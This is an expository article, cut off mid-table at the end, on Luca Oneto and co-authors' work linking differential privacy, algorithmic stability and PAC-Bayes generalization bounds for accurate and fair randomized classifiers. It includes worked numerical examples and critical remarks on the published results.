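# Luca Oneto on differential privacy, algorithmic stability and the generalization of fair classifiers

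## The question and the concepts it needs

Luca Oneto is a machine learning researcher at the University of Genoa. Between 2016 and 2023 he and several co-authors worked on a problem in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when patterns in a sample also hold outside it. The problem concerns classifiers, which are rules that sort people into two classes, such as loan applicants to accept or reject. A developer can measure how accurate and how fair a classifier is on its training data, and can train it in a way that protects the privacy of the people in those data. Oneto and his co-authors asked which of these properties also hold for people outside the data.

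According to sAIfer Lab's profile *Luca Oneto*, he received his doctorate in computer engineering at Genoa in 2014 and is now a full professor there, after a period at the University of Pisa. He wrote most of the privacy papers with Sandro Ridella and Davide Anguita, both at Genoa, and Francesca Cipollini joined them for one. His co-authors on the fairness papers are Michele Donini, of the Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia and Amazon Web Services; Massimiliano Pontil, of the same institute and University College London; and John Shawe-Taylor, who helped found PAC-Bayes theory, a family of guarantees for classifiers that make random choices. Two of the papers appeared in the journal *Neurocomputing*. Oneto was an associate editor there for about ten years before he became associate editor-in-chief in June 2026 (University of Genoa, 2026).

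The papers, in order:

- Oneto, Ridella and Anguita (2016), in *Tuning the Distribution Dependent Prior in the PAC-Bayes Framework*, tightened a PAC-Bayes limit on the error of randomized classifiers.
- Differential privacy, a guarantee that one person's record barely affects what an algorithm outputs, came in with Oneto, Ridella and Anguita (2017), in *Differential privacy and generalization*, who derived sharper error bounds for private algorithms.
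- A conference paper by the same three, *Generalization performances of randomized classifiers and algorithms built on data dependent distributions* (2017), compared drawing one classifier for good with drawing a new one for every prediction.
- Oneto, Siri and colleagues (2017), in *Dropout Prediction at University of Genoa*, tried a private learning method on the records of 810 students.
- Further improvements to the privacy bounds, with tests on real problems, followed from Oneto, Cipollini and colleagues (2018), in *Randomized learning*.
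- Fairness entered with Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, who trained classifiers to have similar error rates across groups.
- Oneto, Donini and Pontil (2019), in *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*, extended that method from classification to the prediction of numbers.
- In the same year Oneto, Donini and Pontil (2019), in *PAC-Bayes and Fairness*, bounded the unfairness of a randomized classifier on the population. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, credit this line of work with the first PAC-Bayes bound for fairness.
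- Oneto, Donini and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized learning and generalization of fair and private classifiers*, brought fairness and privacy together.
- Oneto (2020), in *Differential Privacy Theory*, covered the privacy side in a book chapter.
- In 2023 Oneto, Ridella and Anguita, in *Towards Randomized Algorithms and Models that We Can Trust*, argued that one sampling rule can handle accuracy, fairness, privacy and several other properties at once.

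### Training data and population

Write $z$ for one person's record: features, group and true label. The loss $\ell(f,z)$ of a classifier $f$ on that record is 1 if $f$ gets the label wrong and 0 if it gets it right. (Most of the theory also allows losses in between.) The *risk* of $f$ is its average loss over the whole population, and its *empirical risk* is its average loss over the $n$ training records:

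$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\ell(f,z),\qquad \hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f,z_i).$$

The difference between $R$ and $\hat R$ is the *generalization gap*. A developer can compute $\hat R$ but not $R$, so researchers look for limits on the gap. Other quantities, such as measures of unfairness, have their own generalization gaps.

All of this assumes that the training records are independent draws from the same population on which the classifier will later be used, so Oneto's guarantees do not cover a change of population. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, give the example of blood oxygen, which is lower in people in high-altitude cities than in people at sea level, so medical records from one place can be misleading in the other.

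Even without a shift, the empirical risk of a trained classifier tends to be lower than its risk, because the developer used the same data to choose it. Suppose a classifier guesses at random, so that its risk is 0.50. On 10,000 training records, its error rate will be close to 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.005. If the developer tries 1,000 such classifiers, all guessing independently, and keeps the one with the fewest training errors, its error rate will typically be about 0.484, a little more than three standard deviations below the mean. That lower rate is due to chance, and the classifier's risk is still 0.50. A real learning algorithm searches far more than 1,000 classifiers. In the extreme case, it can memorise every training label and have an empirical risk of zero while being useless on anyone new.

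The same thing happens with fairness. If a developer searches for the classifier that treats two groups most equally on the training data, the equality they find will be partly due to chance in those data.

### One draw, or a new draw for every person

Most of Oneto's results concern learning methods that deliberately use randomness. A *randomized algorithm* draws one classifier at random at the end of training and uses it for every decision. A *Gibbs classifier* keeps the whole distribution over classifiers and draws a new one for each prediction, so the same applicant can get a different answer on a second try.

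Suppose we choose between two classifiers, A and B, with equal probability. Among people who deserve a positive decision, A wrongly rejects 10% of group 1 and 30% of group 2, while B wrongly rejects 30% of group 1 and 10% of group 2.

The Gibbs classifier chooses between A and B anew for each applicant, so it wrongly rejects 20% of each group, and the difference between the groups is zero. The randomized algorithm draws from the same distribution but only once, so whether it returns A or B, one group faces three times the other's rate of wrongful rejection for as long as the system is in use. A guarantee for the Gibbs classifier applies to an average over classifiers, and it can hold even when every classifier in the average violates it. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues make this point more generally by distinguishing guarantees for the average hypothesis from "single-draw" guarantees for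 the one the algorithm returns.

### Privacy and stability

Selection does less damage if no single record has much influence on the output of training. Differential privacy and uniform stability are two ways to define this limit on influence precisely.

Call two datasets $D$ and $D'$ neighbours if they differ in one person's record. In the form that Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2015), in *Learning with Differential Privacy*, use, a randomized algorithm $A$ is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours and for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

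$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S].$$

The probability here comes only from the algorithm's own coin tosses, and the inequality must hold for the worst pair of datasets, however unlikely they are. With ε = 0.1 the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105. An outcome that has probability 20% with Anna's record in the data must then have a probability between about 18.1% and 22.1% if someone else's record takes its place. Smaller ε means stronger privacy. (Oneto and colleagues print an inequality of this kind in the 2023 paper but add that a larger ε protects better, which is backwards.)

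Uniform stability asks for less. For a randomized algorithm, Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil (2005), in *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, average the loss over the algorithm's coin tosses and limit how far one record can move that average at any point $z$:

$$\sup_{z}\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{f\sim A(D)}\,\ell(f,z)-\mathbb{E}_{f\sim A(D')}\,\ell(f,z)\Big|\;\le\;\beta .$$

They delete a record, whereas the formula above replaces one, which changes β by at most a factor of two. A deterministic algorithm has no randomness to average over, so the condition applies to the losses directly. Bounds are generally useful only if β shrinks about as fast as $1/n$.

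Both conditions limit the effect of one record. Differential privacy limits its effect on the probability of every set of outputs, including outputs that differ in ways that don't affect any loss, while stability limits only its effect on expected losses. Privacy therefore implies stability. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss equals $\int_0^1 \Pr[\ell(f,z)>t]\,dt$. For every $t$, the event $\ell(f,z)>t$ is a set of outputs, so its probability can grow by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ between neighbours, and so can the integral. Since the expected loss is at most 1, it changes by at most $e^{\varepsilon}-1$, so stability holds with $\beta = e^{\varepsilon}-1$. Wang and colleagues prove the same limit. It is about 0.105 at ε = 0.1, and close to ε whenever ε is small.

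Stability does not imply differential privacy. Suppose an algorithm reads 10,000 labels, each 0 or 1, and outputs their mean as its prediction for everybody, and the loss is the distance between prediction and label. Changing one label moves the mean by 0.0001 and changes any loss by at most that much, so the algorithm is very stable. But it is not differentially private for any finite ε, because if the mean is 0.4000 on $D$ and 0.4001 on $D'$, the probability of the output 0.4000 falls from 1 to 0. Someone who already knows the other 9,999 labels can work out the last one from the output. Any deterministic algorithm whose output ever depends on the data has two neighbouring datasets with different outputs, so it fails in the same way. Differential privacy therefore requires randomness, which is one reason randomized algorithms are so prominent in this work.

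That privacy also limits the generalization gap is the milestone on which Oneto's 2017 papers build.

### The basic PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes theory reaches a guarantee by another route. The developer fixes a distribution $P$ over classifiers, the *prior*, before seeing the data, and chooses a second distribution $Q$, the *posterior*, afterwards. The price of the guarantee depends on how far the second has moved from the first. The measure of that distance is the *KL divergence*,

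$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}\ln\frac{q(f)}{p(f)},$$

where $q$ and $p$ are the densities of the two distributions. It is zero if $Q=P$. If the prior spreads its weight evenly over $N$ classifiers and the posterior puts everything on one of them, it is $\ln N$. A KL divergence of 5 thus corresponds to singling out one classifier from about 148.

Write $R(G_Q)$ and $\hat R(G_Q)$ for the risk and empirical risk of the Gibbs classifier that draws from $Q$, meaning the averages of $R(f)$ and $\hat R(f)$ under $Q$. The bound that Oneto and colleagues take as their starting point in *PAC-Bayes and Fairness* holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training data:

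$$\big|\hat R(G_Q)-R(G_Q)\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}\qquad\text{for every } Q \text{ at once.}$$

The inequality holds for all posteriors simultaneously, so the developer may look at the data first and then choose $Q$ in any way.

The proof shows where the prior comes in:

1. For one classifier $f$, let $\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(f)\|R(f))$ be the KL divergence between two coins with those error rates as their biases. Over random training sets, the average of $e^{\,n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(f)\|R(f))}$ is at most $2\sqrt n$.
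2. Average this over $f$ drawn from $P$. The limit $2\sqrt n$ survives because $P$ does not depend on the training set, so the order of the two averages does not matter. By Markov's inequality, the average under $P$ is at most $2\sqrt n/\delta$ except with probability δ.
3. For any function φ, $\mathbb{E}_{Q}\,\varphi\le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb{E}_{P}\,e^{\varphi}$. This step moves from the prior to any posterior, and it works for all of them at once. With $\varphi=n\,\mathrm{kl}$ and Jensen's inequality it gives $n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(G_Q)\|R(G_Q))\le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)$.
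4. Pinsker's inequality, $2(a-b)^2\le\mathrm{kl}(a\|b)$, turns this into the square root above.

For $n=10{,}000$, a KL divergence of 5 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is $\ln 4000\approx 8.29$ and the bound is $\sqrt{13.29/20{,}000}\approx 0.026$. With 95% confidence, the Gibbs classifier's risk lies within 2.6 percentage points of its training error. A KL divergence of 500 would raise that to about 16 points. Picking one of the 1,000 random guessers gives a KL divergence of $\ln 1000\approx 6.9$ and a bound of about 0.028, which is above the 0.016 that luck produced.

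The fourth step loosens the bound when errors are rare. At a training error of 5%, the square-root form puts the risk below about 7.6%, while solving the inequality in step 3 directly puts it below about 6.2%. Bastian and colleagues use the tighter form. The KL term is the main part of the bound that the developer controls. Oneto's papers keep it small by using the Boltzmann distribution, in which a classifier's weight falls exponentially with its loss.

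### Two fairness gaps and a running example

The *equal opportunity gap* is the absolute difference between two groups in error rate on people whose true label is positive. Writing $R_{g,+}(f)$ for the error rate of $f$ on the positive cases of group $g$, it is

$$\big|R_{1,+}(f)-R_{2,+}(f)\big| .$$

An error on a positive case is a wrongful rejection, so the groups' acceptance rates on positive cases differ by the same amount as their error rates. For more than two groups, Oneto and colleagues take the average distance between each group's rate and the mean of the groups' rates. With two groups, this average is half the difference between the two rates, but the theorem for two groups uses the full difference.

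The *demographic parity gap* is the absolute difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions, regardless of the true labels. A classifier that makes no mistakes has an equal opportunity gap of zero, but its demographic parity gap equals the absolute difference between the groups' rates of positive cases, which can be large.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 records of loan applicants, where a positive label means that the applicant would repay. Group 1 has 3,000 positive cases and group 2 has 1,000. A trained classifier accepts 2,400 of the positive cases in group 1 and 700 of those in group 2. Its error rates on the positive cases are 0.20 and 0.30, so its equal opportunity gap on the training data is 0.10. These counts are not enough to calculate the demographic parity gap, which also depends on the decisions about the 6,000 applicants with negative labels.

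Group 2 contributes most of the uncertainty, because it has a third as many positive cases. If someone had chosen this classifier before looking at the records, the usual sampling-error calculation would put the population gap within about 0.03 of the measured 0.10, with 95% confidence. But the classifier was learned from those same records, so that calculation doesn't apply.

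## How differential privacy limits the generalization gap

If the learning algorithm is differentially private, however, a measurement on the training records is almost as good as one on new people.

To see why, let $D'$ be the dataset $D$ with one training record $z_i$ replaced by $z'$, the record of a new person drawn from the population.

1. Training on $D$ uses $z_i$. Averaged over datasets, coin tosses and the choice of $i$, the loss of $A(D)$ on $z_i$ is the expected empirical risk.
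2. Training on $D'$ does not use $z_i$. For $A(D')$, $z_i$ is just another member of the population, so the average loss on it is the expected risk.
3. The two datasets differ in one record. Privacy implies stability, so the two average losses differ by at most $e^{\varepsilon}-1$.

Therefore

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}\,\hat R(A(D))-\mathbb{E}\,R(A(D))\,\big|\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}-1 .$$

At ε = 0.02 the limit is about 0.020. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) describes this argument as folklore already known to experts. Its weakness is that it applies to an average over all possible training sets, while a developer has only one. Markov's inequality converts it into a statement about a single training set, but the number of records must then grow polynomially in 1/δ, so high confidence requires very many records.

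Dwork and colleagues proved something much stronger. For any classifier $f$, some training sets are misleading, in that the error rate of $f$ on them is well below its risk. If someone chose $f$ in advance, Hoeffding's inequality (the standard limit for averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1) puts the probability of being misled by $t$ or more at no more than $e^{-2nt^2}$. The worry is that a misleading training set also makes the algorithm more likely to choose $f$. By Bayes' rule,

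$$\frac{\Pr[D\mid f]}{\Pr[D]}=\frac{\Pr[f\mid D]}{\Pr[f]} .$$

The right-hand side compares how often the algorithm returns $f$ on this dataset with how often it returns $f$ overall. Changing one record changes this ratio by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Across $n$ independent records the effects mostly cancel, so the logarithm of the ratio typically varies by about $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, not $\varepsilon n$. As long as ε is no larger than $t$, that uses up at most half of the exponent $2nt^2$. Setting $t=\varepsilon$ gives the Hoeffding-type bound that Oneto, Ridella and Anguita set out to improve:

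$$\Pr\big[R(f)\ge\hat R(f)+\varepsilon\big]\;\le\;3e^{-n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here ε is both the privacy parameter and the bound on the generalization gap. As Oneto and colleagues point out in their paper on student dropout, choosing the confidence level therefore sets both the privacy and the accuracy, through $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln(3/\delta)/n}$. With 10,000 records and 95% confidence, ε is 0.020. For a classifier chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 0.012.

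The dropout study followed that recipe. Oneto and colleagues trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on 90% of the 810 records, so ε was about 0.075. They repeated this over 100 random splits. The private forest correctly classified 73% of test students as regular, irregular or dropped out, against 79% for an ordinary forest and 83% for an improved one. Most of the added errors confused regular with irregular students. Oneto and colleagues conclude that privacy does not significantly reduce quality, which is generous given a drop of five to ten points. Their table also seems inconsistent with their data, since dropouts are 19% of the records but only about 13% of the test cases.

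### Sharper bounds when errors are rare

Hoeffding's inequality treats every classifier's errors as if they were as variable as coin tosses. On 10,000 records, the standard deviation of the error rate is 0.005 for a classifier with risk 0.50, but only 0.001 for one with risk 0.01. Chernoff-type inequalities account for this difference through the error rate, and Bennett-type inequalities through the variance of the losses.

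The difference is largest for a classifier, again chosen in advance, that makes no errors on the 10,000 records. If its risk is $r$, the probability of no errors is $(1-r)^{10{,}000}$, which falls below 5% once $r$ passes 0.0003. The upper limit on its risk at 95% confidence is therefore 0.0003, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.012, forty times as much.

In 2017 Oneto and colleagues derived bounds of both types for private algorithms, which *Tighter Generalization Bounds for Iterative Privacy-Preserving Algorithms* (He, Wang and Tao, 2021) restates. The confidence level is again $1-3e^{-n\varepsilon^2}$. The main term shrinks with the square root of the training error in the Chernoff version and with the square root of the variance in the Bennett version. The rest is of order ε². With no training errors, the Chernoff version comes to $6\varepsilon^2+6/n$, or about 0.003 in the running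 example. That is far below 0.020, but ten times the 0.0003 for a classifier chosen in advance, because the bound for private selection has larger constants. At high error rates these constants cancel the advantage.

### The Boltzmann distribution

All this needs a learning algorithm whose ε the developer can set. Oneto's papers get one from a construction that the mathematician Olivier Catoni published in 2007 for a different purpose, namely to keep the KL divergence in PAC-Bayes bounds small. Catoni's prior and posterior are both Boltzmann distributions:

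$$p(f)\propto e^{-\gamma R(f)},\qquad q(f)\propto e^{-\gamma\hat R(f)} .$$

The posterior favours classifiers with few training errors. At γ = 0 it ignores the data, and at very large γ it nearly always picks the classifier with the lowest training error. The prior does the same with the true risk. Nobody can compute it, since nobody knows the risks, but it does not depend on the training records, and PAC-Bayes theory asks for nothing more. The bound uses only the KL divergence, and with these two distributions

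$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\gamma\big[R(G_Q)-\hat R(G_Q)\big]-\gamma\big[R(G_P)-\hat R(G_P)\big].$$

The divergence is small whenever the generalization gaps are small. In 2016 Oneto and colleagues noticed that Hoeffding's inequality is enough to bound the gap of the Gibbs classifier that draws from $P$, without a PAC-Bayes argument, because $P$ does not depend on the data. They also left the gap for $Q$ as an unknown on both sides of the inequality and solved for it at the end. With 10,000 records and 95% confidence, their sharpest upper bound on the gap of the Gibbs classifier is 0.025 for γ = 100 and 0.067 for γ = 1,000, compared with 0.027 and 0.087 from the theorem they started with.

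Because γ appears in the prior, the developer has to choose it before seeing the data. Oneto and colleagues avoid this restriction by fixing a list of candidate values in advance and proving the bound for all of them at once, so the developer can pick the best one after seeing the data. The failure probability is then multiplied by the length of the list, but it enters the bound only through a logarithm. With 100 candidates, the limit at γ = 100 rises from 0.025 to about 0.031. In a toy example with up to 200 points on two circles, they judged the loss from tuning negligible. The points were equally spaced, not drawn at random, so the example compares the sizes of the bounds but does not test whether they hold.

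Dziugaite and Roy (2017) showed that a prior can also be chosen using the training data and still yield a valid PAC-Bayes bound, if the algorithm that chooses it is differentially private. They needed this result for Entropy-SGD, a method for training neural networks that in effect tunes its prior on the training data without differential privacy. Available implementations of Entropy-SGD quickly reached zero training error on random labels, which contain no pattern to learn.

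Drawing a single classifier from Catoni's posterior turns out to be private already. Replace one training record:

1. The empirical risk of each classifier changes by at most $1/n$, so its weight $e^{-\gamma\hat R(f)}$ changes by a factor of at most $e^{\gamma/n}$.
2. The probability of a classifier is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. That sum also changes by a factor of at most $e^{\gamma/n}$.
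3. In the worst case the weight rises while the sum falls, so the probability changes by a factor of at most $e^{2\gamma/n}$.

The draw is therefore differentially private with $\varepsilon=2\gamma/n$. (Privacy researchers know this rule as the exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced in 2007.)

A larger γ means better training accuracy and weaker privacy. Suppose there are 1,000 classifiers. One whose training error exceeds the best by $t$ has a weight $e^{-\gamma t}$ times that of the best, and there are fewer than 1,000 of these, so the probability of drawing one is at most $1000\,e^{-\gamma t}$. This equals 5% at $t=\ln(20{,}000)/\gamma\approx 9.9/\gamma$. For 10,000 records, all at 95% confidence:

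| γ | ε | Training error of the draw, above the best | Limit on the gap, one private draw | Limit on the gap, Gibbs classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | at most 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | at most 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.067 |

The column for one private draw uses the Hoeffding-type bound, and the last column uses the 2016 bound.

Ten percentage points is a large loss of accuracy, and with so few classifiers it gains the developer nothing in generalization. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all 1,000 at once limits the gap to 0.022 for any choice among them, even if the developer picks the best one without privacy. The privacy bound is more useful when the set of classifiers is huge or infinite, because it does not depend on their number. The accuracy of the drawn classifier still depends on that number, but only through its logarithm.

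### One private draw against the Gibbs classifier

In two of their 2017 papers, Oneto and colleagues claim that the private algorithm has better generalization properties than the Gibbs classifier built on the same distributions. The top row of the table is consistent with this, with 0.020 for the private algorithm and 0.025 for the Gibbs classifier. The order is reversed in the bottom row and when errors are very rare. For example, if there are no training errors at γ = 100, the 2016 bound limits the risk of the Gibbs classifier to about 0.001, while the Chernoff-type bound for the private draw gives 0.003. So with these constants, the private algorithm's advantage holds at moderate γ and ordinary error rates.

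It is also an advantage in what one can prove. The gap of the Gibbs classifier is the average of the gaps of the individual classifiers, some positive and some negative, so its size is never larger than the average size of a single draw's gap:

$$\big|R(G_Q)-\hat R(G_Q)\big|\le\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}\big|R(f)-\hat R(f)\big| .$$

A single draw therefore can't be the more reliable of the two on average, whatever the bounds are. In 2018 Oneto and colleagues worded the claim more carefully, writing that old and new randomized algorithms generalize better than their non-private counterparts if one uses differential privacy to assess them. They also improved the bounds' constants and rate of convergence again, and reported that tests on several algorithms and real-world problems support the theory's practical value.

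Privacy provides a much clearer case for the single draw. Once the algorithm has drawn a classifier with ε = 0.02, the developer can publish it and use it on a million applicants, and ε stays at 0.02, because no use of a private algorithm's output weakens the guarantee unless it involves going back to the data. A Gibbs classifier draws from the data-dependent posterior again for every prediction. Under the basic composition rule, the values of ε add up, so 100 predictions at ε = 0.02 each give a total of ε = 2. Changing one person's record may then change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to 7.4, compared with 1.02 for the single draw.

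Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) also state a finer rule in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Under this rule, the total ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of predictions, if one accepts a small probability that the guarantee fails. When that probability is one in a million, the total is about 1.1 for 100 predictions and about 15 for 10,000. A total of 15 gives no real protection. Oneto and colleagues acknowledge in 2023 that the Gibbs version does not protect the people in the data.

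### Thresholdout

Developers usually train a model several times with different settings, checking each version on a holdout set (records kept out of training) and adjusting. After enough rounds, they have fitted the model to the holdout set too. Dwork and colleagues point to competitions on the platform Kaggle, where final scores on unused data often show that entrants overfitted to the test set behind the public leaderboard.

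Thresholdout, which Dwork and colleagues published in 2015, puts a private algorithm between the developer and the holdout set. The developer starts by choosing a threshold $T$, a noise level and a budget $B$, and the algorithm adds random noise to $T$. Then, for each candidate classifier:

1. The algorithm computes the error rate on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than the noisy threshold plus some fresh noise, it returns the training error. The developer learns only that the two agree.
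3. Otherwise it returns the holdout error with noise added, subtracts one from the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

With $T=0.02$, if a candidate has error 0.080 in training and 0.085 on the holdout set, the developer will usually get back 0.080. If the errors are 0.02 and 0.09, the developer will usually get back something near 0.09, and the answer uses one unit of budget. The privacy loss depends on the budget, not on the number of candidates, so the developer can check a very large number of them as long as few overfit. Because the developer sees the holdout set only through private answers, every later candidate is also the output of a procedure that is private with respect to the holdout records, so the generalization bounds apply to it.

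In 2017, Oneto and colleagues recommended Thresholdout for choosing between models and estimating the error of the chosen one, and they used their sharper bounds to derive a new guarantee for it. The earlier guarantee, from Dwork and colleagues, was loose. Suppose a developer wants answers within 0.10 of the truth, with 95% confidence, for 1,000 candidates, of which up to ten may overfit. Under that guarantee's explicit constants, the developer would need about 17 million holdout records. If the 1,000 candidates were listed in advance, an ordinary holdout set of about 530 records would be enough. Dwork and colleagues say they chose simple constants over the tightest ones, but the gap is so large that their theorem is more useful as a proof of principle than for deciding how many records to hold out.

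### Later bounds

Much of the later work concerns *approximate* differential privacy, which lets the inequality fail by a small added probability. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) gives a simpler and quantitatively optimal proof that private algorithms generalize. *On the Generalization Properties of Differential Privacy* (Nissim and Stemmer, 2015) proves a bound for every approximately private algorithm and shows that the bound's failure probability is within logarithmic factors of the best possible.

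He and colleagues describe their 2021 results as strictly tighter than existing work. They compare them in detail with those of Nissim and Stemmer, whose limit of 13ε they reduce to 4ε for ε up to 0.2. For the pure form of privacy that Oneto uses, the Hoeffding-type bound already had a limit of ε, so 4ε is not an improvement there. They also extend the guarantee to larger ε, which they stress matters in practice because deep learning experiments have used values as large as 10. But for ε above 0.2 their limit is $1.2(1-0.9e^{-\varepsilon})$, which passes 1 at about ε = 1.7. The gap cannot exceed 1 for a loss between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative for larger ε.

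Their experiments are more informative about everyday practice. They trained neural networks on three image datasets and, at every pass through the data, measured the generalization gap and how well an attacker could tell which images had been in the training set. Networks that leaked more about their training images also had larger gaps. But both leakage and the gap grew with training time, which may partly explain the correlation.

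Another line of work assumes that only finitely many different records are possible. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Bassi and Skoglund (2020), in *Upper Bounds on the Generalization Error of Private Algorithms for Discrete Data*, used this to limit how much the output can depend on the dataset, and Liu, Shiu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Error of Differentially Private Algorithms via Typicality*, strictly improved their bounds. Those results limit the average gap. For a single draw, Liu and colleagues work with *maximal leakage*, written $\mathcal L$, a measure of how much the output can reveal about the dataset. For losses between 0 and 1,

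$$\Pr\big[\,|R(f)-\hat R(f)|\ge t\,\big]\le 2e^{\mathcal L-2nt^2}.$$

For an ε-private algorithm that chooses among $N$ classifiers, $\mathcal L$ was already known to be at most the smaller of $n\varepsilon$ and $\ln N$. With 1,000 classifiers, $\ln N$ is 6.9, and the gap is at most 0.023 at 95% confidence for any ε. For ε between $1/n$ and 1, Liu and colleagues add the limit $(K-1)\big(1+\ln(n\varepsilon+1)\big)$, where $K$ is the number of possible records.

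In the running example with ε = 0.02, this limit improves on $n\varepsilon=200$ only if $K$ is at most 32, that is, if records have at most five yes-or-no fields, including group and label. With five fields, it gives 195. Those fields allow 16 combinations of group and features, so there are $2^{16}$ possible classifiers, and $\ln 2^{16}$ is about 11. For rules that sort people into two classes, counting the classifiers always gives the smaller number, so the new limit on leakage does not improve on what was already available for the classifiers in Oneto's papers.

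## Bounding the unfairness of a randomized classifier

All the bounds so far limit the generalization gap of an average loss. An equal opportunity gap is the absolute difference between two averages, each over the positive cases of one group, so those bounds do not apply to it directly. Oneto and colleagues solved this in their 2019 paper by applying the basic PAC-Bayes bound once for each group. Their 2020 journal paper with Shawe-Taylor keeps the result and connects it to stability and differential privacy.

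### One bound for each group

Write $\Delta(f)$ for the equal opportunity gap of a classifier on the population and $\hat\Delta(f)$ for its value on the training data. For the Gibbs classifier, the gap is the difference between its two average error rates, $\Delta(G_Q)=|R_{1,+}(G_Q)-R_{2,+}(G_Q)|$. The proof has three steps:

1. By the reverse triangle inequality, the absolute values of two numbers differ by no more than the numbers do. So $|\hat\Delta(G_Q)-\Delta(G_Q)|$ is at most $|(\hat R_{1,+}-\hat R_{2,+})-(R_{1,+}-R_{2,+})|$.
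2. Collecting the terms by group, this is at most $|\hat R_{1,+}-R_{1,+}|+|\hat R_{2,+}-R_{2,+}|$.
3. The positive cases of a group in the training data are a random sample of that group's positive cases in the population. The basic bound therefore applies to each term, with the group's own number of positive cases, $n_1$ or $n_2$, in place of $n$.

Each application can fail with probability δ. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, for every posterior $Q$ at once,

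$$\big|\hat\Delta(G_Q)-\Delta(G_Q)\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt{n_1}/\delta)}{2n_1}}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt{n_2}/\delta)}{2n_2}} .$$

The smaller group contributes more to this sum. In the running example, $n_1$ is 3,000 and $n_2$ is 1,000. With δ = 0.005 and, in the best case, a posterior equal to the prior, so that the KL divergence is zero, the margin is 0.11, of which 0.041 comes from group 1 and 0.069 from group 2. Another 3,000 positive cases from group 1 would reduce the margin by 0.011, while another 1,000 from group 2 would reduce it by 0.019. More data on group 1 alone could not bring the margin below 0.069.

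Even this best case is nearly four times the 0.03 that the usual sampling-error calculation gave for a classifier chosen in advance. The theorem adds the two groups' errors as if both were at their largest at the same time and in opposite directions. It also allows for error rates near 50%, which vary most from sample to sample, and the failure probability here is 1% instead of 5%.

### The fair posterior and its prior

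The developer still has to choose a posterior with a small KL divergence. Donini and colleagues had trained classifiers in 2018 by minimizing the error subject to a limit on the gap. For a suitable λ, this amounts to minimizing the error plus λ times the gap. Oneto and colleagues put that cost into Catoni's pair of Boltzmann distributions:

$$q(f)\propto e^{-\gamma[\hat R(f)+\lambda\hat\Delta(f)]},\qquad p(f)\propto e^{-\gamma[R(f)+\lambda\Delta(f)]} .$$

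With λ = 1, one percentage point of unfairness counts as much as one point of error. Suppose one classifier has an error of 0.15 and a gap of 0.10, and another has an error of 0.20 and a gap of 0.02. Error and gap sum to 0.25 for the first and 0.22 for the second. The posterior therefore gives more weight to the second classifier, though it is less accurate, by a factor of about 1.35 at γ = 10 and about 20 at γ = 100.

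This prior, like Catoni's, is valid but unknown, so the developer needs a bound on the KL divergence that uses only known quantities. Here $c(f)$ is the cost on the population and $\hat c(f)$ is the cost on the training data.

1. The inequality for Catoni's pair holds here too, with the cost in place of the risk: $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_Q[c-\hat c]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_P[c-\hat c]$.
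2. Both averages are generalization gaps, and PAC-Bayes bounds limit them. The limit for $Q$ contains the unknown KL divergence. The limit for $P$ does not, since the divergence of $P$ from itself is zero.
3. The unknown divergence is now on both sides, in the form $\mathrm{KL}\le a\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}+b$. Solving for it gives the theorem.

With probability at least $1-6\delta$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le a^2+2a\sqrt b+b,$$

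$$a=\gamma\left[\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2n}}+\lambda\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2n_1}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2n_2}}\right)\right],$$

$$b=2\gamma\left[\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}+\lambda\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(2\sqrt{n_1}/\delta)}{2n_1}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(2\sqrt{n_2}/\delta)}{2n_2}}\right)\right].$$

Everything on the right is a count or a setting that the developer chose.

The published proof mistakenly treats the average gap of the classifiers in $Q$ as the gap of the Gibbs classifier. The two differ whenever some of the classifiers favour group 1 and others group 2. The theorem still holds, because if one applies Pinsker's inequality to each classifier before averaging, the basic bound limits the average of $|\hat R(f)-R(f)|$ over $Q$ by the same amount, which is enough for step 2.

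In the running example, where δ = 0.005, Oneto and colleagues' way of counting gives the fairness margin a total failure probability of 8δ, or 4%.

| γ | λ | KL divergence at most | Margin for the error | Margin for the equal opportunity gap |
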